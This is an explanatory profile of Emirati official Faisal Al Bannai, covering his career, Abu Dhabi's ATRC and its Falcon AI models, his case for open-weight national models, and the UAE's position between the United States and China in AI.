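# Faisal Al Bannai on UAE technological sovereignty and US–China AI competition

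## Who Faisal Al Bannai is and which institutions he speaks for

Faisal Al Bannai is an Emirati businessman and official who heads Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the government body whose institute makes the Falcon family of AI models. He also advises the president of the United Arab Emirates on advanced technology. He argues that countries should not have to depend on AI owned by a few large companies, and that the UAE should build and share its own models. People listen to an official from such a small country on this subject largely because ATRC had already built and shared its own models. TIME, which named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI in September 2024, noted that the Falcon models were by some metrics the best open models when they came out, ahead of those from Meta and Google.

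A *foundation model* is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. Al Bannai described the idea to Aby Sam Thomas in *Man on a Mission*, an October 2024 profile in the business magazine Inc. Arabia. He said that everyone collaborates on the base model, and each company then specialises it, in medicine or law for example, and keeps the specialised version to itself.

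An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can download and run it. Al Bannai and most of the press call these models "open source". That term is imprecise, because a developer can publish a model's parameters without publishing its training data.

*Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run a model. *Sovereign AI* is a state's ability to build, run and control AI under its own law, without depending on a foreign supplier's permission. People in Abu Dhabi often use "sovereign" to mean something more modest. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* quotes Ray O Johnson, chief executive of ATRC's research institute, calling the emirate's AI research "sovereign by design", and describes the benefit as less dependence on external suppliers. An open-weight model reduces this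 dependence, since nobody can recall a copy that a ministry already holds on its own machines, but it does not end it, since the ministry still needs machines to run the model.

### From selling phones to running research

Al Bannai worked in trade before AI. In 1997 he founded Axiom Telecom, which sold mobile phones designed by companies elsewhere. According to Thomas, it grew into a $2.5 billion business and one of the Gulf's largest phone distributors. Al Bannai told TIME that it was then "too early for us as a country to capture" the internet boom, and he told Thomas that the UAE was not ready for the first or second wave of the web. He thinks AI is different because success now depends on how fast a country moves and on whether it has digital infrastructure, data and talent. He says the UAE has these, and he did not include domestic chip-making in the list.

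His second company was the cybersecurity firm DarkMatter, founded in 2014 according to Thomas and in 2015 according to the Associated Press. Its record bears on whether foreigners trust him. In February 2018 the Associated Press reported in *UAE cyber firm DarkMatter slowly steps out of the shadows* that the firm had close business ties to the Emirati government and had hired former CIA and National Security Agency analysts. It also reported activists' fears that the firm could use such expertise against human rights campaigners. Al Bannai replied that DarkMatter did no hacking. He said government agencies made up 80 per cent of its customers, called its work for them "a pure commercial transaction", and left the ethical decisions about surveillance to them.

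CyberScoop's *Project Raven* coverage complicates his denial. It reports that in 2021 US prosecutors charged three Americans, all former intelligence operatives, with helping the UAE spy on foreign rivals, activists and US citizens. It also reports that the three worked in a DarkMatter hacking unit and that the State Department debarred them in 2022. Al Bannai was not charged in the case. But his later plans depend on foreign governments running Emirati models and foreign scientists moving to Abu Dhabi, and both groups have reason to ask about the case.

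From 2019 he worked directly for the state. That year the UAE created EDGE, a defence and technology group, and appointed him managing director and chief executive. He oversaw the merger of more than 25 entities into EDGE and later became its chairman. When Abu Dhabi launched ATRC in 2020, he became its secretary general, and he makes most of his statements on AI in that role. In April 2024 President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed appointed him adviser for strategic research and advanced technology affairs. The post carries the rank of minister, as The National reported in *UAE President issues federal decree to appoint advanced technology adviser* (2024).

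He was still presidential adviser and ATRC secretary general in September 2026. Al Bayan's *فيصل البناي* (2026) gave both titles when it carried his statement from the state news agency WAM during the president's state visit to Germany that month. The National's *Germany partnership can 'shape future economy', says adviser to President Sheikh Mohamed* (2026) used only the adviser title. Business Today Middle East's *H.E. Faisal Al Bannai, Chairman, EDGE Group* (2026) listed him as EDGE's chairman in June of that year.

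The German statement is typical of how he talks when he speaks for the whole state. He said that Germany has deep experience in engineering, industry and scientific research, and that the UAE is developing advanced capabilities in AI and autonomous systems and can move a technology quickly from the laboratory into use. He wanted the two countries to develop technologies together, not just exchange knowledge. He often repeats the claim about speed, and he built ATRC to make it true.

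### How ATRC works

ATRC handles governance and policy. EARTO, a European association of research organisations that includes ATRC, describes it as the body that sets the Abu Dhabi government's research priorities for universities and institutes. Three organisations under ATRC do the practical work, and a project passes through them in order.

ASPIRE, which ATRC launched in November 2020 to manage technology programmes, comes first. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Advanced Technology Research Council Announces ‘ASPIRE’* (2020) lists ASPIRE's tasks as defining the problem, setting milestones and monitoring progress. According to Thomas, ASPIRE asks possible clients what problems they have and writes a problem statement from their answers.

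ASPIRE takes that statement to the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the applied research arm. Researchers there work out a possible solution, and a proposal with a timetable and a budget goes back to the client for approval. Once the client agrees, ASPIRE pays for the research. It also represents the client during the project, checking the work against agreed targets and asking for changes of plan where needed.

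VentureOne takes over when TII has a result worth selling. It can license the technology to an existing company or build a new one around it, and the client who brought the problem may well be the first customer. One such company, AI71, sells products based on Falcon. The World Governments Summit's *H.E. Faisal Albannai* page shows that Al Bannai also chaired AI71 in 2024.

The design's advantage is that someone outside the laboratory has to want the work before it starts. Its weakness is that ASPIRE, which is supposed to hold TII to account on the client's behalf, answers to the same council as TII, and Al Bannai runs that council. The real outside check is the client, who has most say at the beginning and the end. The strength of that check depends a good deal on who the clients are, and the state owns many large organisations in Abu Dhabi.

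AI is only part of the portfolio. ATRC's *Our Structure* lists ten research centres at TII:

- AI and digital science
- advanced materials
- autonomous robotics
- biotechnology
- cryptography
- directed energy
- propulsion and space
- quantum
- renewable and sustainable energy
- secure systems

Several of these fields have clear military uses, so Al Bannai's research work is closer to his EDGE chairmanship than it may look. Thomas put TII's staff at 1,200 researchers in late 2024. For the same year, EARTO lists 1,417 employees, 68 patent applications, 60 industrial partners and four spin-off companies across the whole of ATRC, but gives no income figure. Four spin-offs is few for an organisation of that size, though ATRC was only four years old. Without income figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the research covers its costs, as Al Bannai says it eventually should.

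### His three aims, and who may work there

Al Bannai told Thomas that ATRC has three objectives. The first is to make Abu Dhabi a place where people who work on advanced technology choose to live. The second is to do research that helps build a knowledge economy. By this he means research that solves a current problem for a client, company or country in one of six priority sectors, including aerospace, healthcare, food and energy. The third is to build a research community at home with strong links abroad. He cited contracts with more than 80 institutes around the world, and doubted that any other organisation had as many.

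The first aim led the UAE to open its government research centres to staff of any nationality. Most countries, he said, draw 90 to 95 per cent of the staff at such centres from their own citizens, but the UAE's centres "will never be nationalized". In the Gulf, nationalising usually means reserving jobs for citizens rather than taking ownership, and the government already owns ATRC's centres. He is therefore promising foreign scientists that no Emirati will displace them on grounds of nationality. Some have received golden visas, which are long-term residence permits, and a few have received citizenship.

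He treats this as a strength that follows from the country's make-up, since by his figures about 85 per cent of its residents come from elsewhere. He told Thomas that "some might see it as a disadvantage", but that the UAE sees an advantage. It also affects what he can mean by sovereignty. A Falcon model is Emirati because an Emirati government body funds, owns and controls it, whatever its builders' nationalities. That definition is workable, and probably the only one open to a country with so few citizens. Long visas reduce but do not remove the risk that skilled foreigners will leave, perhaps for an offer from another government or a richer company.

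In August 2026 the UAE president set up a National Program for Advanced Sciences and Technologies. Huda Ata reports in *Education, research and future talent* that it will train Emiratis in advanced fields, attract talent from abroad, and support "national sovereignty in vital sectors". Al Bannai sits on the program's higher committee, so he now has a role in an effort meant to produce more Emirati scientists as well as in keeping ATRC's laboratories open to all nationalities. These aims are compatible as long as there are enough posts for Emirati and foreign scientists.

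### The 2024 council, and why G42 is a different organisation

Abu Dhabi has a second technology council with a similar name. In January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued a law creating the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC). According to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, the council makes and carries out policy on research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology. ATRC does research and steers research by others, while AIATC's remit also covers data centres and large investments.

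Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed (also spelled Tahnoun), the UAE's national security adviser, chairs it, and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, is vice chairman. It had only four other members at first, including Al Bannai and Peng Xiao, chief executive of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that works in AI and data centres.

The ruler enlarged the council to eleven members on 23 October 2025, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* shows that both men kept their seats. The council now also includes Sultan Al Jaber, the minister of industry, and Mohamed Al Suwaidi, whom Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* identifies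 as minister of investment and head of the state holding company ADQ.

The council is involved in investment as well as policy. In March 2024 it announced a technology investment company, MGX. The UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notice lists G42 and the state investor Mubadala as MGX's founding partners, but does not list ATRC as a partner. Al Bannai and Peng Xiao both attended a council meeting in June 2025 where members heard updates on ATRC's projects, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*.

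Some press reports understandably confuse ATRC with G42, since the two share a city and a council. ATRC is a government research body whose institute, TII, builds Falcon. G42 is a separately managed company that does not build Falcon. It is at the centre of the US chip deals, and Washington's questions about former Chinese ties concern G42. When Al Bannai promises that the UAE will share its models, he can commit ATRC but not G42. G42's assurances to the Americans about its partners or data centres are little evidence of how TII conducts its research.

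Al Bannai controls the institute that makes the models, but a council sets the policy on infrastructure and investment, which determines how much compute the emirate has and who builds it. He is one of the council's eleven members, and the head of G42 is another.

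## Why he says the UAE should build its own models

When explaining the reasons for Falcon in 2023 and 2024, Al Bannai talked mostly about reputation, openness and control of data. By October 2026 he was talking about the UAE's freedom to set its own priorities, which is a better reason for a state to keep paying for models.

### The reasons he gives

Al Bannai's first reason was reputation. ATRC spent several million dollars training its largest Falcon model in 2023, and he then released it for free. Perrigo reported in TIME in March 2024 that Al Bannai thought a better reputation for the UAE would be enough of a return. He said that before Falcon "we were not on the map", and he credited a team of 25 people with changing that. In September, TIME added that he also expected the release to attract talent. Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open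 models, told Perrigo that the UAE became known almost overnight for training models. Reputation is a good reason to release one excellent model but a weaker reason to keep building them, because it fades once the models fall behind.

His second argument is about concentration of power. "AI should not be controlled by the few," he told Thomas in October 2024, adding that the world at large should be able to use it. A month earlier he had told TIME that countries need a good open alternative to "proprietary AI from the large players", who keep their models' weights and sell access. He had made a similar point in November 2023, when ATRC launched AI71, which sells products built on Falcon. AGBI's *Abu Dhabi sets up business to leverage AI expertise* quotes him saying that people need choices, whether or not they want a proprietary model and however they feel about sharing data. But any good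 open model provides that choice, whoever builds it, and Meta and Alibaba also publish open models, so the argument does not explain why the UAE should pay to build its own.

Control of data is closer to a national interest. Cabral's *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company* reports that Al Bannai said at the AI71 launch that customers give an AI system their most sensitive data to get analysis back, and that he wanted to "bring back control to the owner of the data". A ministry that sends its files to a foreign company's servers has to trust that company and the law it operates under. But it could instead download an American or Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Many countries do something similar. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports that, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research, 56 per cent of sovereign language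 models are adaptations of existing open ones. Data control is therefore a reason to use open-weight models, but not necessarily Emirati ones.

He also told Thomas in October 2024 that the UAE is more prepared for AI than it was for the early internet, which TIME partly credits to two decades of digitising government. This explains why the UAE might succeed at building its own models but doesn't give a reason for building them.

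He later added language and national freedom as reasons. "We're proud to finally bring Arabic to Falcon," he said in May 2025, according to AFP's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model* (2025). In a statement on the next Arabic model, carried by TechAfrica News, he spoke of supporting the region's linguistic and cultural needs. In October 2026, TII released Falcon-Emirati, a model for the Emirati dialect. In an Arabic statement carried by Al Bayan, he said that owning these capabilities inside the UAE gives the country "real freedom" to keep developing them and to set its own priorities.

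That is the closest he comes to a full case for national models, and it is a reasonable one. Foreign developers have little commercial reason to work on a dialect with so few speakers. They can also stop publishing weights at any time, which would leave the UAE with only its old copies. A team that can train a model from scratch could then still build new ones. Counterpoint thinks the risk of relying on foreign models is growing, and cites a recent restriction on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

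Supporting Arabic was probably not the original motive, though. The first Falcon models learned mostly from English web pages, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023). TII had launched an Arabic model called Noor in 2022, but Falcon had no dedicated Arabic version until 2025.

Al Bannai does not use the word "sovereign" in any of these statements, though his colleagues at TII often do. Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at its AI centre, told Worldcrunch that Falcon lets the Emirates guarantee their digital sovereignty and avoid depending on foreign algorithms. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*, Hacid ties openness to "a sovereign capability strategy". Najwa Aaraj, now TII's chief executive, also spoke of sovereign capabilities when TII launched Falcon-Emirati. The difference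 may be just habit, but Al Bannai also wants other governments to adopt Falcon, and a slogan about Emirati sovereignty would do little to persuade them.

### A shared base and private products

Al Bannai also uses the division between a shared base model and private specialised products to explain how a free model can support a business. ATRC works on both, with TII publishing Falcon and AI71 selling products such as RAZI71 for healthcare and MIRA71 for call centres. AGBI reports that at the launch of AI71 he made "a firm commitment to perpetually open sourcing our Falcon AI models".

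Openness also has practical benefits for TII. Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* notes that outside developers test the models and help improve them. ATRC also has a Falcon Foundation, which Computer Weekly describes as bringing together developers, academics, companies and policymakers. Al Bannai said such initiatives steer AI towards transparency and accessibility.

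Even so, people outside TII can use Falcon and adapt their own copies, but TII trains the base model and decides what to release. They also could not easily rebuild it. For the first generation, TII published only 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from a web dataset of about 5 trillion. Another Abu Dhabi institute, IFM, has published more. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026) reports that IFM released six models that September with their training data, code and intermediate versions, so that other researchers could retrace the work.

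The private half of the plan depends on data nobody else has. "We can all scrape data from public sources," Al Bannai told TIME in 2024. "The real jewel is in the private data." TIME's examples are records held by hospitals and state-backed industries, which the UAE is willing to use to train proprietary models for government and business clients. At the AI71 launch, he had called the country's data "the fuel in the AI era".

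This is consistent with his promise, which was only to share the base model, but it weakens the claim that open models keep AI out of the hands of a few. If private data is the most valuable part, whoever holds it has the advantage, and in the UAE that is largely the state and its companies. A hospital in another country can use Falcon for free, but it doesn't get the benefit of a proprietary version trained on Emirati patients' data.

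It is also somewhat unclear who "the owner of the data" is. Cabral reports that AI71's clients will control its models. In healthcare, the client is a hospital or a ministry, not the patient. The promise therefore protects the hospital from its AI supplier, but the patient still has to rely on the hospital and UAE law. Language models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so a model trained on medical records needs about as much protection as the records themselves.

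### What it takes to run a model privately

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes without sending them to anyone else can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, which is known as self-hosting. The main obstacle is memory, because the computer has to hold the model's parameters while it works.

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 180 billion parameters takes up 360 gigabytes, plus memory for the text it is processing. Almazrouei and colleagues say that Falcon 180B typically needs a server with eight specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, and they say that Falcon 7B runs efficiently on consumer hardware such as a computer with Apple's M2 chip.

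With a small model, the hospital needs a good laptop rather than a small data centre and the staff to run it. It still has to keep its machines secure, and a small model usually contains less knowledge than a large one. But small models make data control affordable for organisations that could never have run Falcon 180B.

TII has concentrated on small models since 2024 partly for this reason. Hacid says in Capacity ME's *Inside Falcon* that many people lack high-end chips, so TII wanted models that people could run on their own devices instead of in the cloud. Fast Company Middle East's *The UAE has global AI ambitions. And a long-term strategy to match* quotes Al Bannai as saying in May 2025 that "AI leadership is not about scale for the sake of scale." This position is also convenient for TII, which would struggle to outspend the largest American and Chinese companies.

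### Falcon from 2023 to 2026

TII announced Falcon in March 2023 and released Falcon 40B, which has 40 billion parameters, two months later. According to Thomas, Hugging Face ranked it first among open models for two months. Falcon 180B followed in September. Almazrouei and colleagues found it better than Meta's LLaMA 2 and close to Google's PaLM-2 Large, and counted it among the world's three best language models, along with PaLM-2 Large and GPT-4. On their combined set of tests, the 7B, 40B and 180B models scored 60.8, 67.1 and 70.3. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement says Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B both topped the Hugging Face ranking.

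TII released the 7B and 40B models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software, but put the 180B model under a separate "responsible use" licence.

The models then got much smaller. Falcon 2, released in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and one version could take in images and answer in text. Falcon Mamba 7B, released that August, uses a state-space design, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back over every earlier word, so long documents need less memory. Thomas reports that Hugging Face declared it the best open model of that type.

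Falcon 3 came out at the end of 2024 in four sizes, from 1 to 10 billion parameters. Capacity ME reports that it beat models of similar size from Meta, Google and Alibaba on standard tests. *PoETa v2* (2025), a set of tests in Portuguese, offers some outside support for the comparison with Meta. Falcon 3 7B scored 58.5 on it, while Meta's slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.5. Falcon 3 10B scored 63.5.

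In May 2025 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released Falcon Arabic, a 7B model built on Falcon 3. ATRC said it matched models up to ten times its size. TII reported that it averaged 62.57 over seven Arabic tests, just ahead of the 32B version of AceGPT, an Arabic model, at 61.74. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B averaged 54.26 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.64.

TII released Falcon H1 at the same time, in sizes from 500 million to 34 billion parameters. It combines the state-space design with the transformer, which most language models use. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version Of Its Falcon LLM* says Falcon H1 outperformed comparable Llama and Qwen models.

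An Arabic version of H1 followed in January 2026. According to the Technology Innovation Institute's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), the 34B model scored 75.36 per cent on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. That is impressive for its size, but the other two models were released in 2024.

The other January release was Falcon-H1R 7B, which TII trained to reason at length before answering. It is the Falcon model with the most detailed published comparisons. Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, tested it against seven models with between 8 and 47 billion parameters. These are eight of their thirteen tests, with scores in per cent:

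| Test | What it covers | Falcon-H1R 7B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 88.1 | 86.2 (Apriel 15B) |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 83.1 | 84.4 (GPT-OSS-20B) |
| AMO-Bench | Olympiad mathematics | 36.3 | 26.0 (GPT-OSS-20B) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 68.6 | 72.0 (GPT-OSS-20B) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 61.3 | 68.2 (Apriel 15B) |
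| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 72.1 | 79.2 (Phi-4 14B) |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 53.4 | 69.4 (GPT-OSS-20B) |
| τ²-Telecom | Customer service | 25.4 | 68.4 (Apriel 15B) |

The model is excellent at mathematics for its size and ordinary at much else. It came third on IFBench by Chaabane and colleagues' own figures, though they say it came second. The launch announcement in Aletihad named models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia among those it often beat, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B beat it on seven of the thirteen tests.

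A small model can also use a lot of compute. In a further experiment, Chaabane and colleagues had each model attempt a problem up to 512 times, stopped unpromising attempts early and chose the answer by vote. Falcon-H1R's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to 96.7 per cent, but it generated about 95 million tokens for the 30 problems, or roughly 3 million per problem. Its rivals generated even more, but a hospital with one laptop could not work this way. Hacid told the state news agency WAM in November 2026, in remarks carried by Al Bayan, that Falcon had proved that advanced AI does not necessarily need enormous computing resources. That is true of the memory needed to hold the model, but less true of the computation needed to get its best results.

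The later releases in 2026 were more specialised. Falcon Perception, released in March, finds and outlines objects in an image from a user's description. Technology Innovation Institute's *TII launches Falcon Perception* gives the example request "count the tins of soup". *Falcon Perception* (2026) reports an average score of 68.0 on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false finds. It also shows the model outlining objects more cleanly than Meta's SAM 3 when a request involves written text, position or the relation between objects.

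In October TII released Falcon-Emirati with two other models, one for transcribing speech and one for reading Arabic documents. Al Bayan reports that the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 per cent on Alyah, a test of the Emirati dialect, and beat every open Arabic and multilingual model in the comparison. In the announcement, TII offers the model through its Falcon Chat service and does not mention downloadable weights. If Falcon Chat remains the only way to use Falcon-Emirati, a ministry cannot run it privately, and the model falls outside Al Bannai's promise to keep Falcon open.

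None of these releases looks like the model Al Bannai told TIME he was working on in September 2024, a larger multimodal one to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech. The largest Falcon language model since then has 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth the size of Falcon 180B. TII has produced useful models for vision, documents and speech, but they are smaller and separate rather than one general system.

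Falcon also no longer competes for the title of best open model overall, as it did in 2023. TII now compares it with models that are small or at least a year old. Chaabane and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to play the customer in their customer-service test, but did not include it among the models they compared. Falcon's strengths in 2026 are Arabic and mathematics at small sizes. Counterpoint ranked Falcon H1 first in the world in its index for the first half of 2026, but the index measures sovereignty, based on government ownership, building from scratch, local language and use by the public, so a more capable model could easily rank lower.

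### Who has adopted it

TIME reported in 2024 that Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had signed deals with the UAE to use its models, but it did not say what any of them planned to do with Falcon. Falcon 3's Portuguese results suggest that it would have been a sensible choice for São Paulo, though they do not show that anyone there used it. Until one of these governments describes a working system, the deals are better evidence of diplomatic interest than of adoption.

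There is more evidence of use in the UAE. The operators of TAMM, Abu Dhabi's app for government services, agreed to pilot AI71's models after the company launched, and Middle East AI News reports that the app now includes Falcon H1. Falcon also competes with other Emirati models for Arabic users. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports on Jais 3, a model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42.

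Other Emirati organisations were slower to put Falcon to use. Worldcrunch reported in early 2025 that ministers and public companies had orders to use it but seemed to be struggling to get beyond experiments. It gave the example of M42, a health company that belongs to G42 and is sequencing the genomes of the Emirati population. An M42 executive said that AI models were still too general to make use of the genetic data, and M42 was using Falcon only to improve the handling of medical records.

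## How he places the UAE between the United States and China

Al Bannai has talked a good deal about how a small country can compete in AI, which the United States and China lead, but he has said very little about which of them it should side with. He does not appear to have publicly chosen one, though other Emirati officials have sided with the United States.

He gave his fullest statement on the competition in an interview with the news agency AFP at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2025. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong open-weight model that apparently cost little to make, and shares in US technology companies had fallen sharply. Harris (2025), in *UAE to launch DeepSeek-inspired AI models*, quotes Al Bannai calling this "fantastic news" because it proved that "this game is at its beginning". He said the UAE was learning from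 DeepSeek and would launch more models.

### What he concluded from DeepSeek

He reasoned that if a newcomer with a modest budget can challenge the richest American companies, money and a head start do not decide who wins. In his view, speed matters more, and "small teams, agile teams, agile countries" can be fast. He counts the UAE among them because it is wealthy, attracts talent from abroad and makes decisions from the top while others are still deliberating.

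He was already making the last point before DeepSeek. *UAE Is on a Mission to Become an AI Power* (2025), a repost of Perrigo's 2024 TIME feature, quotes him as saying the country's advantage is "the decision-making power to make it happen". He accepted that a country needs some checks and balances, but thought many places overdo them. The feature adds that the Emirati effort faces no internal critics, and that the authorities are more willing than many Western governments to train AI on citizens' anonymised data. Quick decisions help a state fund a laboratory or build a data centre, but they help less with research, where nobody can order a good result. A government without critics can also quickly make an expensive mistake.

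In a second argument about size, he told an industry forum in May 2024 that AI multiplies what a small population can do, and that a team of five could now produce the output of 120, according to Al Khawaldeh's *Advisor to President* (2024). This is a good reason for a small country to use AI, but it applies equally if the team uses an American or Chinese model.

### What DeepSeek showed, and what it didn't

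DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the model on which it built R1, put the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure covers chip rental for the run but not earlier research and experiments. ATRC could already afford such a run, judging by what it spent on Falcon in 2023, but DeepSeek got much more for the money. Al Bannai was interested in efficiency before R1 came out. TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai* (2024) reports that ATRC was by then trying to get better performance with less. Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu, said at the same Dubai summit that high costs had forced China to find new computing solutions, according to The Circuit's *Baidu’s Li tells Dubai summit AI costs pushing China to innovate*.

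Al Bannai had a point about cost, but DeepSeek is weaker evidence about what a small country can do, because it was a small company in a very large country. Asharq Al-Awsat's *DeepSeek, Chinese AI Startup Roiling US Tech Giants* describes its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as an engineering graduate of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou who made his money with an investment firm, High-Flyer. He could recruit from one of the world's largest pools of engineers, while the UAE has to bring in most of its researchers from abroad. DeepSeek also grew out of a private business, so its success is little evidence of whether fast-moving governments do well.

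Recruiting researchers from abroad can work. Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, said at Johns Hopkins University that many of the people making great discoveries in the United States were born elsewhere (The National, 2025). That supports the UAE leadership's decision to open ATRC's laboratories to every nationality, but it also means that ATRC is competing with American companies for the same people. Emirati officials hope that year-round sun and no income tax will help attract them.

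A large supply of engineers is not enough either. In February 2026, AFP reported in a story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat that analysts thought India was unlikely to have a "DeepSeek moment" soon.

DeepSeek's success is mainly evidence of what China can do. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that senior executives at two leading US AI firms said Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had already made them drastically reassess their lead. But China was second to the United States in AI, so its progress doesn't show that the much smaller UAE can catch up too.

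The UAE has not had a comparable success since. TII's later Falcon models were good for their size, but none unsettled the leading companies as R1 had. In *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground*, Plagmeijer writes that the UAE wants to build the infrastructure that AI runs on rather than compete directly with the United States on the most advanced models or chips. If that is right, the country's position in AI competition depends more on G42's data centres than on Falcon.

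### Whether any country can regulate AI

In the same interview, Al Bannai said it was "delusional" to assume that any country can regulate AI, because "someone else is not regulating in the same way". He argued that a country with strict rules will lose ground to a more practical one, "and life will move on". He still wanted regulation of "a few areas that matter", as long as it did not stifle growth, but Harris does not quote him naming them. On the same day in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned world leaders against excessive regulation.

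Taken alone, the remark makes him sound more hostile to regulation than he is. In May 2024 he had said that domestic and global regulation would become more critical. Al Khawaldeh reports that he expected someone to use AI "in the wrong way" in the near future and hoped the result would not be a major catastrophe. In May 2025 he told a conference in Abu Dhabi that governments faced "a big dilemma" over whether to hold a technology back until they had high assurance about it. *Governments urged to keep up with new tech* (Cabral, 2025) also quotes him as saying it seemed "extremely hard to put any massive brakes on". He seems to think that regulation is desirable but that no single government can do much to slow the technology down.

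He is right that governments want different things. Brookings reports that at one international meeting on AI governance, the US representative emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the European Union warned against a race to the bottom.

Whether his conclusion follows depends on what he means by regulating AI. Although no country can set the rules for everyone, each can decide how its own hospitals and police may use a model, whatever its neighbours allow. The UAE does this itself, and Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* (2023) reports that its government expects close consultation over any AI deployment in the country.

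His argument also supports international agreements, because common rules would remove the advantage of looser ones. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, has moved in that direction. He called for proactive regulation in October 2024, according to The National (2024), and later for stronger global governance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*. In 2023, however, he told Axios that many early efforts at global rules were "non-starters" because they left out some of the world powers and developing economies.

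The best counterexample to "delusional" is US control over the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. US companies dominate the design of these chips, and the US government decides who may buy them. GZERO Media (2024) reports that Sheikh Mohamed asked President Biden for better access to US technology at the White House in September 2024. The Gulf states faced limits on chips partly because the US government feared that they could pass the chips on to Chinese firms. US rules were therefore limiting what Abu Dhabi could build, regardless of how the UAE chose to regulate AI itself.

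This power has limits, as DeepSeek also showed by building a strong model despite US restrictions on chip sales to China. Export rules can limit a country's compute, but they cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Very few countries control anything as scarce as advanced chips. Al Bannai's claim is wrong about the United States but roughly true of the UAE, which could not slow AI down elsewhere.

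### What the UAE has done about China

G42, the company that most worried Washington, chose between the United States and China more than a year before Al Bannai's interview. It had bought servers and other equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, and held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), written after a trip sponsored by the UAE embassy, mentions a more serious allegation. US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly supplied Huawei with technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles.

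In December 2023 G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, in remarks carried by Fortune (2023). G42 later told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese equipment, though a company representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials told the researchers that Microsoft staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment.

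G42's sale of its Chinese shares is less convincing. G42 said it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese companies, and its investment arm said in February 2024 that it had exited all its investments in China. But Bloomberg reported in July that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate. CSIS concluded that this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment.

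Al Bannai did not make these decisions, but he has a past link to G42 through DarkMatter, his former cybersecurity firm. Large parts of DarkMatter reportedly went to G42 after a scandal in 2019, according to the same study.

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 followed in April 2024. Gunia reports that analysts attributed it to the Biden administration's wish to limit Beijing's influence in the region. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the deal came with an agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments, that sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. It also reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments.

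Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that such arrangements could "lock" the UAE into American technology, because moving to another system would be expensive. The researchers were sceptical, noting that G42 was deliberately building services that could run on chips from several makers. But most of those makers are also American, so this reduces G42's dependence on any one supplier more than its dependence on the United States.

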